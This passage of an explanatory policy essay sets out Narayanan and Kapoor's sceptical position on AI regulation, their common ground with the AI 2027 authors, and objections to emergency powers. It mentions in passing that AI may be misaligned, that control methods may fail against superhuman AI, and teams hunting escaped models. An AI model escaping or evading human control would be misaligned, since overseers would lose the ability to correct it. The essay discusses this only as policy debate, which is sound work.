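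They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what their customers might do, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. By this standard, they considered a rumoured order on voluntary pre-release tests fairly mild, and thought it could give defenders useful time.

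Narayanan and Kapoor mainly object to *nonproliferation*, which means keeping dangerous AI capabilities out of most people's hands. Nuclear controls work, at great expense, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. To enforce nonproliferation, a government would have to license new models and restrict open ones, then tighten the rules as capabilities grew. A single discovery that made training cheaper could make these controls ineffective.

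They would spend the money on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Hospitals, schools and power grids would get AI-assisted security tests, and more organisations would pay people who report security flaws. For biology, governments would screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to try to get past these defences. These measures work whether or not an attacker uses AI.

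Narayanan and Kapoor cite software security as a precedent. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find flaws on a scale no human can match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems. The precedent has limits, because AI agents can now also carry out the attack, which those tools did not do. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful, such as when 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites.

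The short lag behind the best models supports their case less than it seems to. The lag is short partly because developers are allowed to publish their models' weights, so it is little evidence of what a restriction that also bound Chinese companies would achieve. Those making this case also concede that resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, at which the US government has performed badly. Their argument is strongest as a rule for using whatever time restrictions provide, because a country that delays dangerous models by eight months and repairs nothing will be just as exposed when they arrive.

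### Agreement with the authors of AI 2027

In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* lists 11 points of agreement, and grew out of a workshop where participants had looked for strong disagreements about the near term and found none.

Both sides expected AI to be at least as important as the internet, and thought it might soon beat human experts on most existing benchmarks while still failing at tasks such as booking a flight. They also agreed that AI would be a normal technology before *strong AGI*, but would not be one if strong AGI arrived within a decade. Strong AGI means systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best people but faster and more cheaply.

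The rest concern policy. The two sides agreed that:

- nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned;
- current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons or data centres;
- companies should face independent audits and disclose their safety measures, and the law should protect whistleblowers;
- governments need technical staff who can follow the industry;
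- the spread of AI through the economy is generally good;
- rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it.

All five shared the forecast that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but a year later Lifland and colleagues gave roughly even odds that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. The policy list still applies despite that change, because its measures make sense on either view.

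They still disagree about how much these measures can achieve. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect methods of control other than alignment to fail as AI becomes superhuman, which would make alignment essential. Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI would have to develop through contact with the real world, which would slow its development, and that people would keep control in other ways.

### Measures a sceptic could accept

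The table sorts measures by Narayanan and Kapoor's published positions. Entries that begin "probably" or "depends" are inferences from their criteria.

| Measure | Position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection | For | Useful however capable AI becomes |
| Government staff who can test models | For | Governments can coordinate defences that AI companies cannot provide |
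| DNA screening; security tests for hospitals and grids | For | They also stop attackers who don't use AI |
| Training engineers to run a grid by hand | Probably for | Helps in any long blackout |
| Export controls on chips | A modest step, but weak against misuse | Capable models are widely available anyway |
| Rules on AI research that runs without human involvement | Narayanan is open to them | People could lose control of the process |
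| Legal power to suspend a dangerous model | Depends on the limits | Less objectionable if a legislature sets them and courts can review each order |
| Permanent team to hunt for escaped models | Probably against | Few uses if the danger never comes |
| Licences for new models, or a ban on open ones | Against | Restricts people who have done no harm |
| International halt on large training runs | Probably against | Restricts research in advance and needs lasting powers |

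Narayanan comes closest to those who want to pace AI when he is open to rules on automated research. In his September note, he argues that people can stay in control without supervising every task if they can check the work at enough points. A fully closed research loop would remove those points, and he considers it a better target for regulation than the size of a training run.

Other sceptics would accept different kinds of preparation. Bender and Gebru's allies might welcome audits but distrust any that AI companies pay for. For people who share Marcus's doubts, Sarma and colleagues suggest focusing on governing narrow AI and avoiding excessive preparation. The Trump administration opposes slowing AI, but it launched Gold Eagle to coordinate repairs to software flaws.

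### Objections to preparation itself

An organisation set up to prevent AI catastrophe has a reason to keep finding signs of one, because its budget depends on the threat. AI companies can also gain from warning about AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, whose industry is trying to build superintelligence, warned the public in November 2026 that "superintelligence is arriving".

People who study these risks sometimes publish results that make the risks look smaller. METR reported that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down, and Active Site's trial found no clear benefit from AI for novices in a biology laboratory. Publishing such results is evidence of honesty, but the incentive remains, and it can affect which questions a group chooses to study. Funders can weaken it by giving testers a broader job, such as assessing all kinds of cyber risk, so that they would still have work if catastrophic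 AI never arrived.

Another objection is that discussing catastrophic AI risk wastes attention. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one version of this in survey experiments published in 2025, and found that reading about existential risk did not make people less worried about AI's immediate harms. The public may be able to worry about both, but ministers and parliaments have limited time. The objection is therefore strongest against exercises and plans that would be useful only if people lost control of an AI system, and weak against measures that also protect hospitals from ordinary criminals.

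Emergency powers may also outlast the emergency. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that terrorist attacks with dynamite helped expand the FBI's surveillance. American officials later treated encryption software as a danger, restricted its export and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations reversed those restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. If the restrictions had lasted, they would have weakened the security that people now rely on against cyberattacks.

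Some advocates of preparation share this worry, including the Institute for Progress, whose criteria rule out a regulator open to misuse. The institute's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposes asking companies to publish more about the science of AI voluntarily and limiting compulsory disclosure to matters such as safety incidents and risk management.

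Legislators can give an emergency power an expiry date, define what triggers it and let courts review its use. Those safeguards take time to negotiate, so a government that waits for a disaster will probably act by decree instead. Anyone who fears unchecked emergency powers therefore has a reason to want limited ones written into law beforehand, even if they doubt the powers will ever be needed.
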